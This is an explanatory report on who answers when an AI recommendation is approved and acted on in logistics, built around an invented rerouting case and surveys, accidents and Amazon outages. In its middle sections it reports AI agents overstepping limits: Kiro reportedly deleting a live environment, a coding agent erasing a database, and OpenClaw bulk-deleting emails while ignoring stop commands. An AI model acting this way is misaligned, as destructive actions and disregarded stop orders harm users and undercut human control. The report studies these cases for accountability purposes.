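# Who is responsible when an AI recommendation is approved and acted on in logistics

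## From starting an AI run to acting on its recommendation

Responsibility for AI-recommended actions in logistics concerns who should answer when a company or public body acts on an AI system's proposal and the action goes wrong. Organisations that move and store goods use AI to propose rerouting a lorry, reordering stock before it runs out, or dividing tasks among warehouse staff. In the cases considered here, one person starts the system, another approves its proposal, and the organisation then acts. Each may have a reasonable case that the others are responsible.

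A *run* is one execution of an AI system on a given task, from the instruction or trigger to the output. A *recommendation* is an action that the system proposes and that takes effect only if someone or something authorises it. The *initiator* is the person who starts a run or sets the schedule or trigger that starts it. The *approver* is the person whose consent the organisation requires before anyone carries out a recommendation. The *organisation* is the company or public body that uses the system in its operations and in whose name the action happens, and the *vendor* is the company that supplies the system. *Authority* is the recognised power to start, approve, change or stop an action, and much of the argument about responsibility is about how much of it a person had at the time.

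### The rerouting example

This report uses one invented case to illustrate every view. A storm closes a motorway that a distribution company uses for most of its traffic between depots. A planner at the company starts a rerouting run, and within minutes the system recommends 240 changes. None can go ahead without the consent of the duty manager, who has two hours before the lorries must leave, or 30 seconds per change. The duty manager approves them, and a carrier, an outside haulage firm paid to move the company's loads, carries them out. One change sends a consignment of chilled medicines to a depot whose cold store has failed. The recommendation was based on out-of-date data that still listed the cold store as working. The medicines warm up and spoil.

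The parties are the planner, the duty manager, the company, the vendor and the carrier. In the example, it is unclear why the data were stale. Depot staff may have reported the fault late, the company may refresh its depot records only once a day, or the vendor's software may have kept an old copy. Each possibility suggests that someone different was responsible, and the duty manager could not tell which was true during those two hours.

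### Who can change the outcome, and what they know

An operational action of this kind passes through six steps: trigger, data, recommendation, approval, execution and correction.

Here the planner's instruction starts the run. The planner decides which loads to include, how far ahead to plan, and whether punctuality counts for more than fuel. The planner could also have kept chilled goods out of the run and routed them by hand, which might well have saved the medicines. At this point the planner knows that the motorway is shut and time is short, but does not know what the system will recommend and has no particular reason to be thinking about one cold store. If an automatic alert had started the run, the initiator would be whoever wrote the alert rule, perhaps months earlier and with no knowledge of this storm.

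When the person who starts an AI run doesn't need anyone else's approval, a mistake in the instructions can affect many people. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* retells two such cases that Leeron Walter, a vice president at the employee-monitoring software company Teramind, described to Bloomberg. At a major US retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At a consumer electronics company, a mistake in a prompt put a flagship device on sale at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it before the company fixed the error. The accounts name neither company, and Teramind has an interest in such stories, so they illustrate how these errors can spread but not how common they are. The Vietnamese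 newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh notes that people can find an error in an AI-assisted draft before it goes out, whereas a system with permission to send or publish can spread the error before anyone steps in.

The people who could prevent an error in the data are mostly absent when the system runs. A rerouting system typically searches for a low-cost way to assign loads to roads and depots without breaking any constraint. In the example, chilled goods may go only to a depot with a working cold store, which the system checks by reading a field in the depot's record. The field listed the cold store as working when it was broken, so the recommendation fit the data but was wrong. Depot staff could have prevented this by reporting the fault sooner, the company by refreshing its records more often, and the vendor by building the software to reject any depot status more than an hour old. These people understand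 in general how the records reach the system, but they do not know that a load of medicines depends on this one field today.

The system then produces its recommendation, and much of what influences the approver was decided before that day. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader points out that before anyone clicks "approve", the system has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. One of his examples is a procurement director who formally chooses a supplier, but from a ranked list. His article is opinion, but the mechanism is easy to see in the rerouting case. Suppose the duty manager's screen has 240 lines, each with one proposed change, and does not show the second-best depot for the medicines or the age of the record behind the best one. The vendor designed that screen and the company accepted it before either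 knew which loads would appear on it.

The duty manager can approve, reject or alter each line. When a person alters or rejects a recommendation, this is called an *override*. Unlike the planner, the duty manager can see what the system proposes, and probably knows the depots well. A phone call to the depot would have settled the matter but taken several minutes. The duty manager could also have spent more than the average thirty seconds on some changes and less on others. If twelve of the 240 changes involved chilled goods and each of those got five minutes, those twelve would take an hour, leaving about 16 seconds for each of the other 228. This works only if the screen allows sorting by type of goods. Rejecting a change was not automatically safe either, since medicines stuck on a lorry near a closed motorway may also spoil.

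Conditions like these may indicate *nominal oversight*, in which a person formally approves but lacks the time, information, skill or power to decide otherwise. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what it fails to flag, could make this worse. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 45% of the 3,600 business decision-makers surveyed by the research firm Vanson Bourne believed that their staff use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. These are beliefs about colleagues, so they may overstate or understate the problem.

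Once the recommendation is approved, the company sends out the new instructions and the carrier's drivers follow them. The carrier knows from the paperwork that the load is chilled, and it can read the temperature in its own trailer, but it does not know why the destination changed or what the alternatives were. On arrival, the driver may be the first person to know both that the load needs cold storage and that the depot has none. The driver can still save the consignment by refusing to unload and calling the company, but may leave it on the dock if the schedule is tight.

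EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those able to monitor, detect and recover across most or all of their agents had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. Organisations with these capabilities made up only 6% of the sample, roughly a hundred, and EY notes that the findings show correlation, not causation.

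Correction is what people do after someone notices a fault. In EY's survey, 65% of organisations reported that they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, while 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents. In logistics, halting the software is the easy part, because a lorry already on the road keeps going. Someone with authority has to reach the driver and find another cold store with room before the medicines warm past their limit. Someone also has to correct the depot's record, or the next run will send more chilled goods to the same place. Over the six steps, people tend to learn of the fault late, at the depot gate or afterwards, but the harm is easiest to prevent early, when a planner sets the scope or an engineer decides how old a record may be. Much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility comes from this gap in timing.

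### Five senses of "responsible"

Calling the duty manager "responsible" for the spoiled medicines can mean at least five things, and people who seem to disagree about a case are sometimes using the word in different senses.

In the thinnest sense, calling the duty manager responsible means that the duty manager caused the harm. A common test is whether the harm would have happened without what the person did or failed to do. By that test, the planner, the duty manager, the carrier, whoever left the depot's record out of date, and the storm are all causes. This is too broad to settle who should answer for the harm. The test can also be too narrow. If the medicines would have spoiled on the closed motorway anyway, the approval did not cause the loss by this test, even if it was careless.

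A person's role depends on what their job was before anything went wrong. The planner had to keep goods moving during the closure, the duty manager had to decide on the recommendations, and the carrier had to deliver the load at the right temperature. Someone can do their job well and still be involved in a disaster. Roles can also leave tasks unassigned. It may have been nobody's job at the company to check how old the depot records were, in which case nobody there neglected that duty.

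Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences for it. The duty manager owes an explanation to the operations director, and the company owes one to the hospital that was waiting for its medicines. Someone who owes an explanation is not necessarily at fault, and a good explanation may end the matter. But the person has to be able to give one. Three weeks later, a duty manager who spent half a minute on the line about the medicines may be able to say only that it looked like the other 239 lines.

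A person is blameworthy if they acted wrongly and have no adequate excuse. The two usual excuses are that they did not know or could not have done otherwise, and both depend on the details. Ignorance is a weak excuse if the duty manager clicked past a warning on the approval screen that the cold store's status was fourteen hours old, but a strong one if the screen showed only a green tick. If the duty manager had asked the month before for a second approver during storms and the company had refused, some of the blame shifts to the company. If the planner had heard about the broken cold store over lunch and kept quiet, the planner might deserve more blame than anyone, even though the planner's formal task ended when the run began.

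Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm, or exposure to punishment for it. It can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy. The company may owe the owner of the medicines their full value under its contract even if every employee behaved reasonably. It may then try to recover the money from the vendor or the carrier, and how much it recovers depends on its contracts with them. The duty manager could owe the owner nothing, even if the manager deserves serious blame.

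So when a consignment spoils, the carrier may be one of the causes, the duty manager accountable for the decision, a negligent record-keeper to blame and the company liable. Of these roles, the AI system can only be a cause. In *Agentic AI at Scale*, MIT Sloan Management Review's account of an expert panel it assembled with Boston Consulting Group, Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere observes that AI lacks legal personhood, so nobody can sue or imprison it. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF adds that software cannot be accountable for its decisions, but the people who make and deploy it are.

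### The Wharton survey

Managers have no settled view on which of those people should be responsible. The best-known evidence is "The Adaptive Advantage: Who's Winning With AI and How", a study by the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and the research firm GBK Collective, led by Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe. It appeared on 13 October 2026 as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). The full sample was 1,416 leaders and entry- and mid-level employees at US companies, according to Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). The findings on blame concern the more than 1,000 leaders in that sample.

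Entrepreneur reports that about a quarter of respondents said the employee who uses the AI should answer for a serious error. Another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Korst told Bloomberg that when he asks senior executives this question, they most often say they have never thought about it.

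The split is striking, but it is less clear what respondents disagreed about, because neither Entrepreneur nor Báo Hà Tĩnh quotes the question. Entrepreneur variously reports who "is responsible", who "should answer" and whom respondents "blamed", which are three different matters for the reasons above. The same respondent might have picked the employee when thinking about discipline and the risk team if asked about preventing a repeat. Báo Hà Tĩnh says the question was about a chatbot, which is very different from a system that moves lorries. The agreement between the two outlets is also weaker support than it looks, because both draw on the same Bloomberg article, which Bramwell (2026) reposted the next day in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*

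The answer options also fit the rerouting case badly. "The employee using the AI" could be the planner, who started the run, or the duty manager, who worked through its output. The duty manager might equally count as "the employee's manager". The reported answers include one department of the company but not the company as a whole. No candidate comes close to a majority among the people surveyed who run businesses, but the survey cannot show whether they would separate an initiator from an approver if asked to.

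Workers seem even less certain than their managers. Asana, a work-management software company, asked workers who is accountable when an AI agent fails. According to Startups Magazine, 20% named the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% either thought no one was responsible or did not know. The 39% is not comparable with Wharton's 10% because it combines two different answers. The view that no one is responsible is close to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be blamed. Workers who do not know who is responsible may never have seen a policy.

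According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% of the managers surveyed in the Wharton study let AI do work subject to a person's approval, 35% use it for suggestions or drafts while people make the final decision, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or sample checks. Wharton and GBK Collective confirm the 17%. On these numbers, the approval arrangement in the rerouting example is the most common.

More than half of the respondents in Vanson Bourne's survey said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval, as Help Net Security reports. EY found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. These results differ from Wharton's partly because Vanson Bourne asked what systems *can* do and counted older tools such as robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed clerical steps,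 whereas Wharton's categories describe how people let AI work. All three surveys rely on what managers report about their own firms, and they lean towards large firms. Vanson Bourne surveyed only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the 2025 edition of the Wharton study, as Knowledge at Wharton described it, covered companies with more than 1,000 employees, so neither includes small hauliers. The surveys are not a sound basis for estimating how often a person approves an AI recommendation in logistics, though the practice is clearly widespread. Confusion about it is also widespread, and 37% of respondents in Vanson Bourne's survey said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

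Specialists do not agree either. On the panel in MIT Sloan Management Review, Amit Shah of the company Instalily.ai wants a single accountable human and suspects that calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid naming one. Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer of GitHub, argues for broad, shared responsibility from the start, with duties on those who build the systems and those who use them. For the spoiled medicines, the disagreement comes down to four views. The first holds the planner responsible, because whoever sets a system to work on live operations chooses its task and scope and accepts responsibility for the results. The second holds the duty manager responsible, because no lorry would have changed course without the manager's consent, and the manager was asked in order to have the chance to refuse. The third places responsibility primarily on the company, because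 it chose the system, set the two-hour limit and keeps the gains when the runs go well. The fourth divides responsibility among everyone along the chain, including the vendor and carrier, according to what each knew and could control.

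## The case that the person who starts the run is responsible

The first view holds that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its use, and that this applies to AI. A forklift driver who knocks over a rack of pallets is usually responsible because the driver chose to use the forklift, steered it and could have stopped. Similarly, the person who starts an AI run sets its goal, chooses which data and systems the AI can reach, and decides when to start. If that person had not started the run, nobody else would have had a recommendation to approve.

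One objection is that a forklift goes where the driver steers it, while an AI system may do something its user never foresaw. A defender can answer that users know these systems make mistakes, so their unpredictability is a reason to take more care. The initiator can often do so with little effort, by trying the run on a few loads first, leaving out goods that spoil, or not giving the system permission to act. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 software developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project, and it is hard for people who distrust a tool and use it unchecked to claim that its errors surprised them.

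Some people who start a run accept the blame for what it does. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the tool treated the live site as safe to delete and erased a database holding years of course data. Grigorev eventually recovered the data. He wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent. By letting it both make and carry out the changes, he said, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

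The two retail mistakes described by Leeron Walter of Teramind, the employee-monitoring company, fit the view even better, because the instruction was at fault. The false customer messages prompted thousands of service requests, Entrepreneur reports, and the mispriced device kept its maker's customer-service team busy for weeks. Walter doesn't mention an approver in either case.

### Inherited credentials

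Computer systems often record an AI agent's actions as those of the person operating it. An employee who signs in to a company's systems receives credentials that prove who they are and determine what they may do, and an AI agent can use those same credentials. When the agent sends a command to change a delivery address, the receiving system checks whether the employee has permission and logs the command under the employee's name, whether or not the employee saw it.

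This arrangement seems to favour the first view, because the company gave the employee certain powers and the employee let a tool use them. But the log entry shows only whose permissions the agent used, and the employee may have given the agent far more access than the task needed. For example, a planner who can change any route in the country may give an agent access to every route when asking it to fix one delivery.

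Companies can instead give each agent its own identity and narrower permissions. OpenAI is developing workplace agents with their own credentials, according to Entrepreneur. A company could then tell the agent's actions from the employee's in the log, but it would need another way to connect the agent to the person who started it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that only 28% of organisations can reliably make that connection.

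### The December 2025 outage at Amazon

Inherited credentials are central to a dispute about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the resulting outage was foreseeable.

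Amazon rejected this account in a statement on its website. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that the event affected no other service and that no customers had enquired about it. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

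Amazon's explanation is close to a pure version of the first view, since it treats the AI as a tool and blames the user for the failure. Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, because it sells AI agents to its cloud customers. GeekWire notes that this made the story especially unwelcome. The anonymous employees may have had motives too, since engineers reportedly resented pressure to use Kiro instead of rival tools, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

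"User error" also leaves open which user made the error. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Amazon did not say who had configured it. If the engineer had set up the role, or knew how much it allowed, the case for blaming them is strong. If a colleague had configured it wrongly months before and the engineer had no reason to check, much of the blame belongs to the colleague.

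The accounts conflict on whether a second person should have approved the change. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that such changes would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. Gizmodo reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the company treated it as an extension of an engineer with broad permissions, so it could proceed without those approvals. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* likewise reports that AI tools received the same permissions as their users. These outlets all draw on the Financial Times, so their differences may come from paraphrase.

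Amazon replied that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action. But the request goes to the person using Kiro, so an engineer who clicks "yes" is approving their own run. After the outage, Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that no such rule had bound this engineer. Most plausibly, a second engineer usually reviewed changes of this kind, but this engineer's role allowed them to skip the review.

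Adding these safeguards afterwards does not rule out user error, although The Decoder argues that the two are hard to reconcile. If a warehouse puts barriers round its racking after a careless driver hits it, the driver was still careless. The new rule does suggest that Amazon no longer wanted to depend on one engineer's care.

Amazon had also encouraged its engineers to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, while Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* describes the goal as having 80% of developers use AI for coding at least once a week. That pressure made engineers less free to choose whether to use AI, but a weekly target did not oblige anyone to let an agent change a live system unattended. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering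 playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that helps engineers write code. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

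### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon faced similar questions when its shopping site failed repeatedly the following spring. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. An outage on 2 March gave customers incorrect delivery times at checkout and reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million more. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* takes these figures from press reports.

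A briefing note for a meeting about the outages identified a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that the note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a mistaken draft.

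The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, attributes the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, but also reports that Amazon denies any such requirement exists. Such a rule would have made a senior approver share responsibility with the engineer who started the work.

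Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Even so, Amazon seems to have tightened its checks. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that required additional approvals and more documentation before engineers changed about 335 critical retail systems. Two people had to review each change, according to a report quoted by NDTV. The reset is compatible with the denial if the new approvals applied to every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. *Amazon's Internal Probe* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes Steve Tarcza, a director at Amazon Stores, as saying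 in an April interview that a human must approve every step by which an AI might change something. That person would not necessarily have to be senior.

In both the wiki incident and the rerouting example, a person relied on a recommendation based on stale information. But the engineer also acted on the advice personally, and so had a chance to check it that the planner did not. Amazon described the cause as user error but added that its systems had let the error affect more than it should have. By that account, the engineer may be responsible for the mistake, but the extent of the damage depended on systems that other people had designed.

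### Authorising a task and authorising its result

The main objection to the first view is that authorising a task does not authorise everything an agent does to complete it. Huang distinguishes three levels: task, operation and outcome. People give instructions for tasks, such as "fix this fault". Software permissions usually apply to single operations, such as deleting a file. The harm appears in the outcome, after many operations have combined. A user can approve 47 operations, each reasonable on its own, without seeing their combined effect. In Huang's account of the AWS outage, engineers authorised Kiro to help with coding, but nobody authorised it to judge that deleting a live environment was the right fix.

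The gap can widen during a run. An agent that works for a long time without checking the real system may issue commands based on assumptions that no longer hold (Fortune, 2026). Even an initiator who understood the task perfectly at the start could not have predicted those commands. Initiators also cannot easily learn in advance how a tool tends to fail. Huang cites an index of 30 leading AI agents, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety evaluations.

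An AI agent may not always follow careful instructions. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system lost the instruction to wait, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She used her phone to send it several commands to stop, but it continued until she shut the program down by hand.

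A defender of the first view can reply that the person who started the run gave the agent permission to delete emails when it only needed to read them. An agent can fail to follow an instruction, but it can't do something it lacks permission to do. Initiators would therefore be responsible for the harm that their permissions make possible, even if they never intended it. This is persuasive for a person working alone with their own mailbox, but in a company, the initiator may be unable to narrow the permissions that an administrator has set.

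Huang also draws on a proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome automatically. If nobody can specify the outcome, Huang argues, the instruction amounts to a licence to act. The proposal is sensible because it would make people define success before they start a run, but it might not have saved the medicines. The planner could have required every chilled load to end the day in a working cold store, and an automatic check against the depot's record would still have passed, because the record was wrong.

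### Scheduled runs

Many runs start automatically. A system may reorder stock every night or reroute lorries whenever a traffic feed reports a closure. Defenders of this view can reply that whoever set the trigger and the permissions is the initiator, because choosing them in advance is still a choice. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility under this view by putting every run on a timer.

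The reply works well when one identifiable person made both choices recently. But suppose an analyst wrote the alert rule in 2024, an administrator widened the system's permissions in 2025, and the analyst has since left. The analyst never agreed to the wider permissions, and the administrator may not have known about the rule. The company can avoid this problem by naming a current owner for each scheduled run, who takes the initiator's place. The owner needs the power to change the run or switch it off, because without it they would be responsible in name only.

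Tracing the permissions back this way tends to lead to people more senior than the initiator. Wondrasek cites a survey by the software company CloudBees in which 46% of 213 enterprise technology leaders held the chief technology officer or vice president of engineering ultimately accountable when AI-generated code causes a failure. Those executives seldom start the runs, but they decide how others may use the tools. The employer may also be liable for what its staff do, whichever of them counts as the initiator.

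### The planner's share

In the rerouting example, the planner is responsible for the spoiled medicines under the first view if a competent planner would have set up the run differently. That depends partly on how the company normally works. Including the medicines in the run was a serious mistake if the company's planners usually route them by hand during a storm, but it is hard to fault the planner if every storm run for two years had included chilled goods without trouble.

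The planner also affected how much attention the duty manager could give each change. If the news of the closure had come in time, starting the run an hour earlier would have allowed 45 seconds per change instead of 30. Putting the chilled loads in a small separate run would have helped more, because the duty manager could have examined them together. The planner could have done this knowing only that medicines spoil, without knowing that the cold store was broken.

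On the other hand, the planner did not decide how often the depot records refreshed and could not reroute a lorry. The AWS engineer reportedly let Kiro use a role that could alter a live system directly, while the planner's run could only produce a list of proposals. The two cases would be much closer if the planner's credentials had allowed the system to send instructions straight to the carrier, and the planner had let it do so unattended. The planner should have to explain the scope of the run, but can fairly say that the company had assigned someone else to decide whether each change went ahead.

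## The case that the person who approves the recommendation is responsible

The second view is that the person who approves the recommendation is responsible. The duty manager's approval turned the proposed new destination for the medicines into an instruction that a driver would follow. The planner started the run knowing that someone would check the results before any lorry moved, and the carrier took the new route assuming that someone had.

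Unlike the planner, the duty manager could read the actual proposals. The manager was also the last person at the company who could easily stop a bad change, since rejecting it takes a click, while turning a lorry round may take hours.

The duty manager also had the authority to refuse. When a company requires a person's consent, giving it is a choice. A senior doctor who signs a trainee's prescription is responsible for the dose, because the purpose of the signature is to make sure the doctor checks it. Duty managers accept this power as part of a paid job, and their colleagues rely on them to use it. If the planner had known that nobody would look closely at the changes, the planner might have kept the medicines out of the run.

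Defenders of this view also expect it to improve decisions. People have more reason to check carefully if they will have to explain themselves later, and an approver who can always blame the software has little reason to read the end of a long list of recommendations as closely as the start. Amazon reportedly planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, which would have relied on the same reasoning, though the company denies this.

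The threat of blame helps only if the approver can take more care, and it doesn't give them more time to meet a two-hour deadline. It can also lead to bad refusals. If the company blames duty managers only for bad approvals, a nervous manager will refuse anything doubtful, and the medicines may spoil beside the closed motorway instead of at the depot.

### The model of military command

Armies offer the clearest model of this view. Under the U.S. Army's *AR 600-20 Army Command Policy* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 15 April, "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." They may assign portions of their authority and responsibility to subordinates, and may hold those subordinates responsible for their actions, but commanders keep overall responsibility. This differs slightly from the usual maxim that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility.

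Subordinates can therefore share responsibility while the person in charge remains responsible. Suppose a staff officer draws up a supply plan, a commander approves it, and a convoy delivers fuel to the wrong base. The officer may have to answer for careless work, but the commander is responsible for the delivery either way, even if the mistake was hard to spot. A defender of the second view would treat the rerouting system like the staff officer and hold whoever approves its plan responsible for that plan.

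One weakness of the comparison is that a commander can question a staff officer, while the duty manager had nobody at hand to ask how old the cold-store record was. A commander can also discipline an officer who cut corners, which is impossible with software.

A bigger problem is that commanders control much more than a duty manager does. The Army makes them responsible for every aspect of their unit's readiness, including its training, so they can prepare the people whose plans they will later approve. They are also supposed to give subordinates enough authority to do their assigned duties. When the senior commander of an Army installation delegates duties, he or she must do so in writing and state what the delegation covers and when it ends.

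The duty manager did not choose the rerouting system, train the planner or set the two-hour limit, and so is more like a subordinate who holds part of someone else's responsibility than like a commander. Under a rule like the Army's, the duty manager would answer for the approvals, but whoever runs the company's operations would keep overall responsibility. The military model therefore supports holding approvers responsible, but not solely responsible.

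### Knowledge and control

Command responsibility comes with the post, so a commander can be answerable without being at fault. Blame usually also requires knowledge and control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) apply a version of these conditions to a person overseeing a delivery drone. The overseer is morally responsible for a crash only if they understand why the drone is crashing and how to prevent it, and caused or contributed to the crash. Control is a stricter test than contribution, because a person's approval can contribute to a harm even if they had no real alternative.

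The duty manager did not know that the cold store had failed, which is an excuse only if a careful person in the same position would not have known either. The manager could not phone about every load, because at four minutes a call, two hours was enough for only 30 calls, with no time left to read the other 210 changes. So the manager needed a reason to call about this load in particular, such as a warning about the age of the depot's record. Without such a warning, the manager had little to go on except the knowledge that medicines spoil.

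The duty manager's control was also limited. The screen did not show a better depot, and rejecting all 240 changes would have left the loads on routes through a closed motorway. But the duty manager decided how to divide the two hours, and might have been able to delay a few lorries while someone made calls. How much control this gave the manager depends on whether the company would have accepted the delay.

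Sometimes a person who couldn't have done better at the time is still to blame for an earlier choice. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel can't steer, but could have stopped when they began to feel tired. Similarly, a duty manager would have a poor excuse if they had already worked through three storms under the same thirty-second limit and told the operations director it was plenty. Someone on their first night in the job would have a much better excuse.

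The duty manager has only a green tick to go on and cannot delay the lorries, so meets neither condition. The approval is close to nominal oversight, though the company would still have a record of the manager's consent.

### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the operator of an automated system for failures the operator could do little to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a person working with a complex automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame when it fails.

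One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water in one of the plant's two cooling circuits. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and backup pumps started. But a valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because a worker had left another valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed.

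The operators now faced a mass of alarms. They had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water in the reactor, so they inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. For more than sixteen hours the reactor had too little cooling, and over a third of its uranium core melted. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

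Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the blame stopped with them. Designers had built a control room without the gauge the operators needed. Plant managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble, but kept the reactor running. Workers had also cut corners when testing the valves, on instructions that saved the managers time and money. Like the duty manager, the operators acted on false information, and other people had decided what they could see.

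Regulations can also direct blame towards the operator before anything goes wrong. US rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, although on airline flights a dispatcher must also sign the flight's release. Elish points out that an autopilot meets certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met the standards, and only the pilot is left to blame.

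She sees this problem in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had time to recover but lacked the practice to do so. A company would repeat the flaw in the certification standard if it judged its rerouting software only by whether the software displayed each change and recorded someone's consent.

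Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation-therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Elish notes that the public blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians had no sign of a fault except patients' complaints of pain, and by the time the press covered the accidents, months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. Timing could matter for the duty manager, too. The operations director can see the manager's name in the approval log on the night the medicines spoil, but it may take weeks to discover why the depot's record was out of date.

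Elish draws on a few famous accidents and writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her cases show how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens.

### The Uber test-car death in Arizona

Elish wrote her paper while prosecutors were still deciding what to do about another accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

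The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to step in. Vasquez was looking down, towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

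The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the board found an attentive driver would probably have had time to respond. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its safety drivers, and failing to deal with automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its priority. TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* reports that he described the failings of both the car and its driver as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

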